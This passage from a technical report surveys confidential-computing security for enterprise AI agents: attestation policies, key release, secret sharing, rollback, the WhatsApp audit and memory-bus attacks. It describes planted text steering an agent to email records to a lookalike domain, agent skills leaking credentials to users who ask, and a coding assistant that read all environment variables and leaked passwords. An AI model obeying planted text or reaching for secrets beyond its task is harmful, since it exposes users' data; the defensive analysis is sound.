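Entrust sells an outside module for Azure, and its *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption* (2026) says the customer alone keeps authority over the key-management equipment. That should stop the operator from copying the key, but not necessarily from using it. If the module decrypts whatever the operator's systems send it, the operator can read the records without holding the key. The module, or something else the enterprise controls, needs to check the CVM's evidence before the module decrypts anything.

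*C8s* runs its key service in a CVM. An administrator checks the first copy by hand, and new copies get the service's signing key only after proving that they run the same software. In the recommended setup, the customer keeps the secret on its own server, which checks the requesting workload's evidence and encrypts the secret for that workload, so the key service handles only encrypted data. A fallback setup sends the secret through the key service unencrypted, so someone who had broken into the service could read it.

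Someone who stole this service's signing key could impersonate approved workloads but couldn't decrypt old traffic. The administrator who signs the list of approved software still has to be honest. If the key service and the agents use the same kind of processor, one hardware flaw could expose both.

### Splitting a key so that two of three holders must act

Secret sharing divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5, and gives holder x the share

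f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

The three shares are 1, 6 and 0. Two points determine a line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 can calculate it as 2f(1) − f(2) = 2 − 6 = −4, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, so the key is 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the key plus the random number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and every key from 0 to 10 fits that equally well. For a rule that needs k holders, the owner uses a curve with k − 1 random numbers. Real systems use numbers far larger than 11.

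If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking its share in a year, the key has about a 0.03% chance of leaking. Requiring all three shares would lower this to one in a million. But if each holder also has a 1% chance of losing its share, requiring all three would give the enterprise about a 3% chance of losing the key.

The holders should use different hardware and belong to different companies, or a single flaw or court order could expose several shares. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the messaging service Signal spreads shares of its users' recovery secrets across Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves at several cloud providers.

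Over several years, an attacker might steal one share and later another. The holders can guard against this by refreshing their shares. Together they choose a new random line that is zero at x = 0, for example 3x, and add its values to their shares, which become 4, 1 and 9. The key is still 7, since 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. But combining holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 7. Refreshing works only if the holders delete their old shares.

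Xu and colleagues warn that an administrator who can admit new holders can undo these protections by filling the group with machines they control. In their system, the holders must approve changes to the group, based on attestation evidence and the chip makers' lists of revoked hardware. In tests, computing with split secrets this way was less than 18% slower than with an ordinary secret-sharing system.

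Splitting the storage key protects it only until the CVM rebuilds it, because that CVM then holds the whole key. A signing key can stay split, because the holders can produce a signature together without rebuilding it. Splitting the signing key still would not have stopped the Binance thieves if every holder had accepted the same stolen credentials, so each holder has to check the request for itself.

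### Binding a secret to a build or to a publisher

When the enterprise fixes a bug in its gateway, the measurement changes. If the release policy requires the old measurement, the key service withholds the secret from the patched gateway, just as it would from an attacker's version. The enterprise can avoid this by binding the secret to the publisher that signs the software.

Intel SGX reports both a hash of the code and a hash of the signer's key, and Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes policies for each. The AWS equivalent of the signer hash is PCR8, which covers the certificate used to sign the software image, according to documentation from the software company Anjuna.

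| Secret bound to | After a patch | What can reach the secret |
|---|---|---|
| The exact build | Fails until someone adds the new build | Only the listed builds |
| The publisher | Works at once | Anything the publisher signs, including old versions and test tools |
| The publisher and a minimum version | Works at once | Anything the publisher signs with a high enough version number |

Requiring a minimum version stops the operator from restarting an old, flawed version of the gateway to get the key. It doesn't stop the publisher, or anyone with the publisher's signing key, from getting the key with a malicious program, because they can put any version number on it. If the publisher is a large software company, one of its unrelated products may also qualify for the key.

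If the policy names exact builds, the enterprise should add the new measurement, start the patched CVM, confirm that it can open the disk, and then remove the old measurement. Until the last step, the flawed version can still get the key. The policy editor also has to update the policy for every patch, so the enterprise can't make it immutable.

Skipping the key service makes the problem worse. A TEE can "seal" its data by encrypting it with a key that only the TEE can obtain and saving the result on an ordinary disk. If that key depends on the exact build, the data is lost unless the old version transfers it to the new one before being deleted.

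Binding to exact builds is probably worth the trouble for the employee records, since they are valuable and the CVM's software should change rarely. A fraud-scoring credential that the enterprise can replace in minutes needs less protection, so binding it to the publisher and a minimum version should be enough.

### Replacing keys and removing an agent

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, whether or not anyone has stolen it. It often achieves less than people expect. In the arrangement AWS recommends, one key encrypts the data and a second key, held in the key service, encrypts the first. Replacing the second key is quick, but a thief who already has the first can still read the data. To stop that, the enterprise has to re-encrypt the records with a new key, and even then the old key still decrypts any old copy of the disk.

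Certificates are easier to replace. In *C8s*, a workload must pass attestation again to renew its certificate, so a workload with outdated firmware or a withdrawn measurement loses access when its current certificate expires. *C8s* has no separate revocation list. If certificates last 24 hours, a workload that becomes unacceptable just after renewal stays trusted for nearly a day. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay, but then a shorter outage of the key service is enough to stop every agent.

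Removing an agent completely takes more than one change. Suppose the enterprise drops the outside vendor that supplied its retrieval agent. Deleting the agent's measurement from the release policy prevents future releases, but the agent still has any keys it has already received. The enterprise has to do all of the following:

- stop the agent and revoke its certificate and any authority that other agents delegated to it;
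- cancel its three API credentials at the services that issued them;
- replace the storage key, re-encrypt the data and give the analyst the new key, since both agents used the same disk;
- delete the web addresses and schedules that can start the agent again.

Revoking one agent's access is hard when agents share credentials, because cancelling those credentials also disables the others. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. They consider SPIFFE the most mature option. SPIFFE is a standard for issuing short-lived credentials to a program after checking it, and it helps only with services that accept such credentials.

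Many companies fail to fully remove agents they no longer use. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Arrakis examined thousands of its customers' agents and found that 76% of the enabled ones had not run for 60 days but kept their credentials. Some of these may run only once every three months, but 44% had been idle for 180 days. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents with an unsigned web request. Arrakis's chief executive says agents are not removed because in most companies nobody owns them.

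### How many credentials leak

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets that developers wrote into code on public GitHub in 2025. These include 1.28 million credentials for AI services, 81% more than the year before. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular MCP setup guides often tell users to put credentials in these files.

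GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports a 34% rise in leaked secrets for the year, but public code submissions rose by 43%, so leaks per submission fell slightly. The rise would be only 21% if measured against the 2024 total that GitGuardian originally published, 23.8 million. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that such counts depend on what the detectors cover and how they treat duplicates, and that many of the secrets found may not work.

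More worryingly, of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *99% of repository access tokens never expire* that 99% of the repository access tokens measured by another vendor, BlueFlag Security, had no expiry date, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. Of these tokens, 84% allowed changes to the code, which could include the code of an agent that later passes attestation.

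Agents also leak credentials in a way that ordinary programs don't. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found 520 that leaked credentials, either by mistake or by design. Among the accidental problems, 73.5% came from messages that programmers print while debugging. An ordinary program might write such a message to a log file, but agent frameworks feed it to the language model, so anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get the credential by asking for it.

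The owner of a leaked credential has to cancel it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the code doesn't remove it from existing copies. After developers had removed credentials from 107 projects, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 independent copies.

A CVM can't stop the model from repeating a credential it has read. The better design has ordinary code add the credential after the model writes its request, so the model never sees it. Planted text could still make the agent misuse the fraud-scoring service, but the attacker couldn't steal the credential and use it elsewhere.

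### Rolling back saved state

The hardware protects a CVM's memory only while the CVM is running. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that once the power is off, an attacker can replace the saved state with an older version without being detected. The attacker doesn't need the storage key, because the CVM itself encrypted the older version and its integrity checks still pass.

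*Rollbaccine* (2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten password attempts and saves the count on disk. An attacker who controls the machine can use up the attempts, crash the program, restore an earlier copy of the disk and start guessing again. In the compliance application, the operator could restore old permission rules in the same way. Restoring an old record of what a chain of agents has used would also reset its *Bounded Agents* budget.

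A monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, detects this. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes the usual method. Suppose the counter is at 41. To save its state, the CVM raises the counter to 42 and encrypts that number together with the state. When it restarts, it compares the saved number with the counter. If the operator has restored the previous copy, the saved number is 41 but the counter is at 42, so the CVM stops. A power cut between raising the counter and finishing the save causes the same mismatch, so a harmless crash can look like an attack.

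*CRISP* (2024) finds the hardware counters in Intel SGX too slow and restricted for practical use, and those in separate security chips slow and quick to wear out. Services such as ROTE have a group of machines keep the count instead, which is faster but complicated to set up. Keshavarzi and colleagues' method needs no counter because a restarted machine recovers the latest state from its peers, though this works only if enough of them still have it.

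Some rollbacks are a normal feature of agent frameworks, many of which save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found security failures in all five frameworks it tested. In the *ACRFence* (2026) experiments, an agent repeated a completed action in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. When the action is a payment, the agent may give the repeat a new reference number, so the bank doesn't recognise it as a duplicate. A restored agent can also recover a single-use approval it has already used.

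A hardware counter doesn't help here if the framework treats the restored checkpoint as a new, legitimate state. The service that makes the payment should record which approvals have been used, and keep that record where restoring the agent's checkpoint can't reset it.

### A key-reuse attack on partly shielded models

Software can also reveal a secret that never leaves the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows how to break several designs for running a private model on a customer's own device. These designs use an ordinary GPU for the heavy calculations because the TEE is too small or too slow. The GPU holds the model's weights in a scrambled order, and only the TEE holds the information needed to unscramble them.

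Before sending data to the GPU, the TEE hides it by adding random numbers, called a mask. The GPU multiplies the masked data by the weights, and the TEE subtracts the mask's effect from the result. For a completely new mask, the TEE would have to calculate that effect with the same large multiplication it was trying to avoid. The designs therefore prepare a small set of K masks and their effects in advance, and mix them in new random proportions each time:

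m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

The TEE combines the same masks n in new proportions α each time. Suppose the only stored mask is (1, 1, 0), and the TEE adds five times that mask to the data (4, 2, 9). The GPU receives (9, 7, 9). The first two numbers still differ by 2, as they would for any multiple of the mask.

The attack does the same with more masks. The attacker enters zeros slightly more than K times, so that the TEE sends out only masks, and uses these to calculate a filter that cancels any mix of them. They then enter data containing a single 1, apply the filter and see which position the TEE moved the 1 to. Repeating this for every position reveals the secret order, and with it the model's weights.

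Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes, and their attack also worked at the scale of a 405-billion-parameter model. They ran the attacks on simulations of the published designs and assumed that the TEE was perfect. A verifier would have found nothing wrong, because the approved software was running as written.

They also defeated the check that a system called Soter uses to detect incorrect results from the GPU. Soter's TEE mixes test inputs with known outputs into the real data. It builds every test input from the same ten stored inputs, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, return the correct outputs for them and tamper with everything else.

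Using a new mask every time fixes the flaw, but in their test it raised the wait for the first token from 3.6 to 187 seconds. *Amulet* (2025) describes a possible compromise, in which the TEE prepares new masks for each request in advance. The compliance application doesn't need masks, because its model runs on a confidential GPU. The risk is greater for companies that ship private models to customers' phones, cars or office computers, where such GPUs are rarely available.

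## How a misconfigured system can pass every check

The attack on partly shielded models succeeded even though the approved software was running as written. Ordinary configuration mistakes can do similar damage, and exploiting them takes much less mathematics. Attestation shows how a machine is set up, but someone has to write the rules for which set-ups are acceptable. If those rules are careless, the verifier will accept an insecure machine whose signature is valid.

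### The WhatsApp audit

The most detailed public evidence comes from WhatsApp's Private Processing. Meta built this service to let a language model summarise users' messages without Meta being able to read them. The model runs in CVMs with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, and the WhatsApp app on the user's phone acts as the verifier. Before the launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for flaws and to treat Meta's own engineers as possible attackers. Hess, Hussain and colleagues report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) that six consultants found 28 problems in four weeks, eight of them high-severity.

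In all eight cases, the app could have accepted validly signed evidence and still sent messages to an insecure system. Five came from checks that the app or the CVMs left out, two from inputs that the measurement didn't cover, and one from a build process that outsiders couldn't verify. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and left eight minor ones open. It partly fixed the other four, two of which are high-severity.

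Nobody is known to have exploited these flaws, but they show what a well-funded team can overlook.

### Debug mode and other hardware settings

Debug mode lets the host inspect a CVM's memory. This helps developers find bugs, but it removes the protection against the operator. The chip still signs a report for a CVM in debug mode. On AMD, the debug setting and the measurement are separate fields, so a verifier that compares only measurements won't detect debug mode. The verifier also has to read the debug field and reject any report that shows debugging is allowed.

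WhatsApp's app did this correctly but ignored five other fields in the same part of AMD's report. One controls whether the host may attach a kind of memory device that could help an attacker put old data back into the CVM's memory. Another controls whether the host can read the processor's power use, which can give clues about secrets. Meta replied that its kernel didn't support these settings yet.

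Hess and colleagues recommend rereading AMD's list of settings after every firmware update. A new version may add a protection that an older policy doesn't require.

### Outdated firmware

The verifier needs a minimum firmware version and a reliable source for the machine's version. On AMD, the version appears both in the report, which the firmware writes, and in AMD's certificate for the attestation key.

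Suppose the minimum is version 7, and an attacker has taken over a chip that runs version 3. The attacker can make the firmware write "7" in the report. But version 3 can't derive the attestation key for version 7, so it has to sign with an older key, and AMD's certificate for that key shows the older version. WhatsApp's app checked only the report and would have accepted this machine. The app now requires the versions in the report and the certificate to match and to meet the minimum.

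The minimum can also go out of date. WhatsApp's developers set it in the app's code, so after AMD fixes a flaw, the developers have to raise the minimum and users have to install the update. An enterprise that never raises its minimum will keep accepting firmware that attackers have since learned to break.

### Files outside the measurement

The measurement of WhatsApp's CVMs covered the software image but not a disk of settings that the host supplied at startup. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have used this file to set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes a program load extra code.

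1. The engineer puts a malicious program on the disk and gives it a name ending in ".json".
2. On the same disk, the engineer adds a line to the settings file that points LD_PRELOAD to the place where the CVM will put its copy of the program.
3. During startup, the CVM copies the settings file and the program into its own file system. It accepts the program because a wildcard rule tells it to copy every file in a certain folder with that ending.
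4. The CVM reads the settings file and runs the malicious program with full privileges. Its measurement is the same as before.

Other inputs can cause the same problem. The first three in the table come from the audit. The fourth is a risk to MCP tool servers that the Confidential Computing Consortium describes in *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, since some package managers don't require signatures. The consortium's members sell confidential computing products, but here they describe a way to defeat those products.

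| Input | What an attacker could do | Correct check |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | Make the CVM load hostile code | Accept only expected names and values |
| Tables describing the machine's hardware | Define a fake device that reads and writes the CVM's memory | Verify the tables during the measured startup |
| GPU | Connect a device that imitates a protected GPU and records the data | Verify the GPU's signed report, and shut down if it fails |
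| Package that a tool server downloads at startup | Supply an altered package | List the package's exact hash in the measured image |

Meta had switched on the GPUs' confidential mode but never checked their attestation evidence. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws in confidential systems that use the LUKS2 disk-encryption format. These flaws let someone with access to the disk read and change its contents.

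The auditors' general rule is that a CVM should either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile.

### Expected values copied from the running machine

In the toy example, the approved software gave a register value of 90, and the version with an altered gateway gave 31. Suppose the cloud operator has already altered the gateway when the enterprise's team first starts the CVM on the operator's server. The team never calculated the expected value, so it saves the 31 from the report as the reference value. Every later check of the altered software would then pass, and the verifier would reject the correct gateway.

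The team should calculate the value from its own build, on a computer the operator doesn't control. Customers of another company's software often can't do this. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) covers 115 TEE projects from a public list and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Of these, 81 published no reference value, and 22 of the 81 published no source code either. A customer of one of those 22 has to ask the supplier for the value or copy it from a running machine.

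### Checks that fail without stopping anything

A system fails open if it carries on after a check has failed. WhatsApp's CVMs had a startup program that checked models and prompts against a public log. The configuration made this program run before the main service, but the line that should have stopped the service from starting after a failed check had no effect. When the auditors altered one of the files, the program printed an error message, but the service started normally.

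The fix is to make the main service require a successful check and to shut the CVM down otherwise. Meta has since done this. The mistake is easy to miss because a test with correct files succeeds whether or not the check works. Trail of Bits thinks tests with deliberately wrong inputs would have caught many of the problems the audit found.

### A wildcard in a tool policy

A policy can be dangerous even when the machine enforces it perfectly. Suppose the enterprise wants the analyst to email only the auditor's company, and an administrator permits any address that matches this pattern:

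*auditor.example

The pattern also matches an address at fake-auditor.example, a domain that a stranger could register. Planted text could make the analyst send employee records there. The gateway would be following the policy file, which would have the approved hash.

Wildcards can also permit more over time. A rule that allows every tool whose name begins with "records_" might at first cover only two tools, one for searching and one for reading. If the supplier later adds "records_export", the analyst can use it immediately, even though the policy and its hash haven't changed.

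The policy should list exact addresses and tools. A second person should read it before the verifier accepts its hash, and the tests should include addresses and tools that the gateway must refuse.

### Reproducible builds

A measurement is useful to outsiders only if they can connect it to readable source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical program. A customer, or an expert working for many customers, can then read the code, compile it and compare the measurement with the one in the evidence. Without a reproducible build, outsiders can use the measurement to check that the software hasn't changed, but not to learn what it does.

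Wilde and colleagues could reproduce the measurements of only 10 of the 115 projects, seven from public instructions and three with help from the developers. The 91% failure rate includes closed-source products and research prototypes, which were never likely to be reproducible. But even among the 27 projects that published source code and a reference value, 17 failed.

Builds failed to match for mostly mundane reasons. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework came out differently unless the builder used the same folder path as Microsoft. Versions of Nginx and MongoDB for Intel SGX included a new certificate in every build, so no two builds could match. Build tools that fix the version of every component helped. Three of the seven non-academic projects with such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that didn't specify a build system. Ten of the 12 developers that Wilde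 and colleagues interviewed neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility.

Meta's images weren't reproducible either, and Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could have exploited this. A developer replaces the CVM's startup program with one that compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The new program behaves normally in tests, and Meta publishes the measurement as usual. But 4 bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the developer can keep changing a malicious file until the first 4 bytes of its hash match. A reviewer with only the finished image would probably never find the change. Meta has since automated its builds and records which source code went into each one, but outsiders still can't reproduce the complete image.

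### Public logs of released software

Trusted Computing Group suggests a public log of releases, called a transparency log. Before using a new version, the company adds that version's measurement to the log, and customers' software refuses to connect to any version that isn't listed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log for WhatsApp.

The app has to check the log entry carefully. Before Meta fixed the app, it also accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored. Entries never expired, so an engineer could have brought back an old image with a known flaw. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the security company NCC Group, also found this problem. Their *Security and Privacy Assessment* lists it among its three most notable findings, while Hess and colleagues gave it their lowest severity rating.

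The current rules are stricter. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), log entries for CVM images expire after a few weeks and those for models after a few months. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, with a signature that is valid for 24 hours. A host that held back newer lists could therefore keep using a withdrawn version for up to about a day.

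The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. It could show one history to a researcher and another to a user, who would have to compare every entry to notice. Hess and colleagues suggest linking the entries, so that each new log value D depends on the previous one and on the new entry T:

D(new) = H(D(old) || T)

Changing an old entry would then change every later value, and two people could confirm they had seen the same history by comparing only the latest value. Meta says its log is still a simple list without the tree of hashes that many public logs use.

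Outsiders also can't inspect everything on the list. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, so the public log contains only their hashes. These hashes cover the contents of the files but not their names. Someone could therefore rename the files to make the system use one prompt in place of another without changing the hashes. Meta hasn't solved this problem and relies partly on internal controls to prevent it.

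### Who checks the verifier?

Meta writes both the software in WhatsApp's CVMs and the app that checks it. The app's source code isn't public, although researchers can examine the compiled program. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in closed-source parts, to protect its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or with Fastly, which relays the traffic. This is still better than an ordinary server, where Meta could read every message on its own.

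An independent verifier avoids this conflict of interest, but it may have flaws of its own. The open-source verifier Trustee has 11 built-in modules for different kinds of evidence. *TrustMee* (2026) warns that these modules run with the host's full privileges and use large libraries written in languages prone to memory errors. An attacker chooses the evidence the verifier has to read, so a bug in one of these libraries could let the attacker take over the verifier with a malformed report. *TrustMee* instead separates the checking code from the host program. The host program reports the code's hash, so the policy can require a known version.

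Someone still has to write that policy, and *TrustMee* lists a faulty policy among the ways a verifier could accept a false state. Running a second verifier protects against bugs in the first, but not against mistakes in a policy they share.

The enterprise can test its verifier with deliberately bad evidence. The tests should include a CVM in debug mode, outdated firmware, a reused nonce, an altered gateway and a GPU that fails its check. The verifier should reject all of them, and the agents should receive no data. The enterprise should repeat the tests after every policy change.

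The Confidential Computing Consortium wants ready-made tools and guides so that non-experts can check attestation reports. These would probably prevent many beginners' mistakes, but a flaw in a widely used tool would affect all its users.

### Mistakes in open-source projects

Flaws in the measured code itself seem to be more common than missing attestation checks. Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Trust Is Insecure*, studied 241 open-source projects that use Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone, an older protected region found in many phones and other devices. They found insecure practices in 61 projects (25.3%).

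| Mistake | Projects |
|---|---|
| A key or other value that should be secret or random is written into the code | 25 |
| The program prints secrets in its log | 19 |
| The program doesn't check the size or format of its input | 11 |
| The program doesn't check who is calling it, or skips attestation | 6 |

Correct attestation could have helped with at most the last six. In the other 55, the evidence would have accurately identified a flawed program. One project printed its encryption key to the debug output, where the untrusted operating system could read it. Turning off the hardware's debug mode wouldn't have stopped this, because the program itself printed the key.

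The four counts add up to 61, but Niu and colleagues say that many projects had several problems, so each project may be counted in only one category. The study also leaves out CVMs, which contain much more software and probably more settings to get wrong.

### Exposed gateways and databases

The largest numbers come from systems exposed to the internet. LiteLLM is a gateway that stores a company's credentials for several model providers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found 3,074 of these gateways on the open internet, 294 of which accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234". In November, Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* described attackers who used AI agents to find such servers and steal their credentials. Amazon observed these attacks on decoy servers, so they show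 attackers' interest but not how many companies lost credentials.

In September, *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) reported more than 16,000 cases of AI-built applications leaving their databases open. Access rights were set incorrectly, and the affected services held personal data, messages and payment information. The same month, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests). Only 2% had a standard web login. Some of the others may have been protected in another way, and some may have held nothing of value.

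An agent can also respond badly to a missing setting. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked working passwords.

| Evidence | Failures counted | Failures that correct attestation checks could have stopped |
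|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings in the WhatsApp audit | 8 | 5 |
| Insecure open-source TEE projects | 61 | At most 6 |
| LiteLLM gateways with the example key | 294 | 0 |
| AI-built applications with open databases | Over 16,000 | 0 |
| AI endpoints without a standard web login | About 36,000 | 0 |

The zeros are there because the attackers got in through the systems' normal means of access. If a LiteLLM gateway with the example key ran in a CVM, its attestation evidence would be valid, but a stranger could still log in as administrator. As with the fraud-scoring credential, attestation could reduce the damage if the model providers also demanded evidence from callers. It could also help if the verifier compared the access settings with a reviewed version, but a developer who forgot to restrict access to a database probably wouldn't have written that check.

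Attacks on the machines that run a model are harder to count. In October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells protection for firmware and hardware, described a demonstration with Nvidia in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The demonstration reportedly showed how an attacker who compromised AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting the attack. Because this is a vendor's account of an attack its own products are meant to stop, it provides little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

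### How the settings multiply

Suppose the enterprise must decide, for each agent and each tool, whether the agent may read data, whether it may change data, and whether it may pass its access to another agent. If everything that needs a credential counts as a tool, the two-agent application has four tools and the five-agent version has eight.

Attestation adds 17 settings for each machine. Nine are hardware settings that the WhatsApp auditors recommend checking, including debug mode. The enterprise also has to choose the minimum processor firmware, the expected GPU firmware, the accepted measurements, the maximum age of the evidence and the release policy for the storage key. Finally, it has to decide which log to accept, when the log's entries expire and where to find the list of withdrawn versions.

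The last two rows of the table assume that each setting independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a figure chosen for illustration.

| | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents × tools × permissions | 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 | 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 |
| Attested machines × settings | 1 × 17 = 17 | 3 × 17 = 51 |
| Total settings | 41 | 171 |
| Chance of at least one mistake without attestation | 11.3% | 45.2% |
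| Chance of at least one mistake with attestation | 18.6% | 57.6% |

Attestation can make a mistake more likely without making the application less secure. If the enterprise forgets to forbid debug mode, the cloud operator may be able to read the records, but it could also have read them on an ordinary server. A mistake in the 120 permissions can be worse, because it may expose the records to anyone who can send the agents text.

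Most of the 120 permissions should be "no", so a gateway that refuses everything by default leaves far fewer to set by hand. The enterprise can also share 15 of the 17 attestation settings among its three machines and set only the accepted measurements and the key-release policy separately for each. That reduces the 51 settings to 21, but a mistake in a shared setting would weaken all three machines.

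## Attacks on the chip and on the link between evidence and machine

An enterprise can get every setting right and still accept false evidence if someone has copied the key that signs it. In 2025, researchers showed that anyone who can open an Intel server can copy this key with equipment costing less than $1,000. Others found that an attacker can sometimes pass off one machine's evidence as another's without opening a server.

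### Why encrypted memory can leak

Server processors encrypt a CVM's data in memory to hide it from anyone who reads the memory chips. Current processors use deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. An observer without the key can see when a value repeats at the same address.

Suppose the analyst checks each payment and writes "clear" or "suspicious" to the same place in memory. Someone recording the encrypted traffic sees one of two values each time, such as 7F or C2. They can't decrypt either value, but if they know the verdict on one payment, they can work out all the others. Private keys can leak in a similar way, because signing software handles a key in small pieces and an observer may learn to recognise each piece.

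An attacker can record this traffic by putting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace the weakness to a trade-off between the strength of the protection and the amount of memory it covers. SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Server processors can protect a terabyte, but they use deterministic encryption and don't prevent an attacker from replacing current data with old data.

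### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the interposer does | Reads memory traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Reads memory traffic |
| Generation of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer one |
| Platforms | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
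| Attestation keys | Extracted from SGX | Within reach on SGX | Extracted from Intel's platforms |

All three attacks require physical access to the server. In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used second-hand electronics to extract an SGX attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They explained in The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with this key can pass for genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection and reading the user's data.

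Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or restore old contents. AMD's table of memory pages doesn't prevent this, because the redirection happens outside the processor. KU Leuven says Intel and AMD had released software fixes for BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024. Those fixes look for redirected addresses while the server starts, before Battering RAM's interposer begins redirecting them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4 memory.

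TEE.fail extends WireTap's approach to newer servers. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this would cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies Intel's attestation keys from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", meaning fully patched. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign evidence for any software, on any computer.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The difference may come from where each platform keeps its attestation keys. *TEE Anchor* names SGX and TDX, but not SEV-SNP, as platforms that keep them in main memory.

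### Borrowing another computer's GPU report

TEE.fail also bypassed Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking anything on the GPU, because only the CPU's evidence links a GPU's report to a particular CVM.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can fake that link by signing evidence for a CVM that doesn't exist and attaching a real report from a GPU in another computer. Chuang and colleagues did this to applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One of them, a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any hardware protection.

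### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel (2025) said in response to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, as it had stated in 2021, so it didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the same reason.

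In their replies, neither company promises new encryption hardware. Intel recommends an integrity mode that can help against redirected addresses and is already available on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel doesn't claim that this mode stops an interposer that only reads. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't change the encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

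Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to withstand attackers with physical access. The manufacturers stated in advance that they exclude physical attacks, but many of their customers use the technology as if it protected against them. Chuang and colleagues found applications that rely on TEEs to avoid trusting the machine's operator. They demonstrated the problem on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain ecosystem that processes millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator there could have extracted secrets and profited from other people's transactions undetected.

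The compliance application has the same problem in a milder form. The enterprise uses attestation to avoid trusting the cloud operator, but the operator owns the building and can open the servers. Attestation still protects the records from staff who work remotely, and they are probably the large majority of the operator's staff.

### An AMD root secret that software can reach

Some attestation keys are vulnerable even without physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the host and its firmware, which a cloud operator has.

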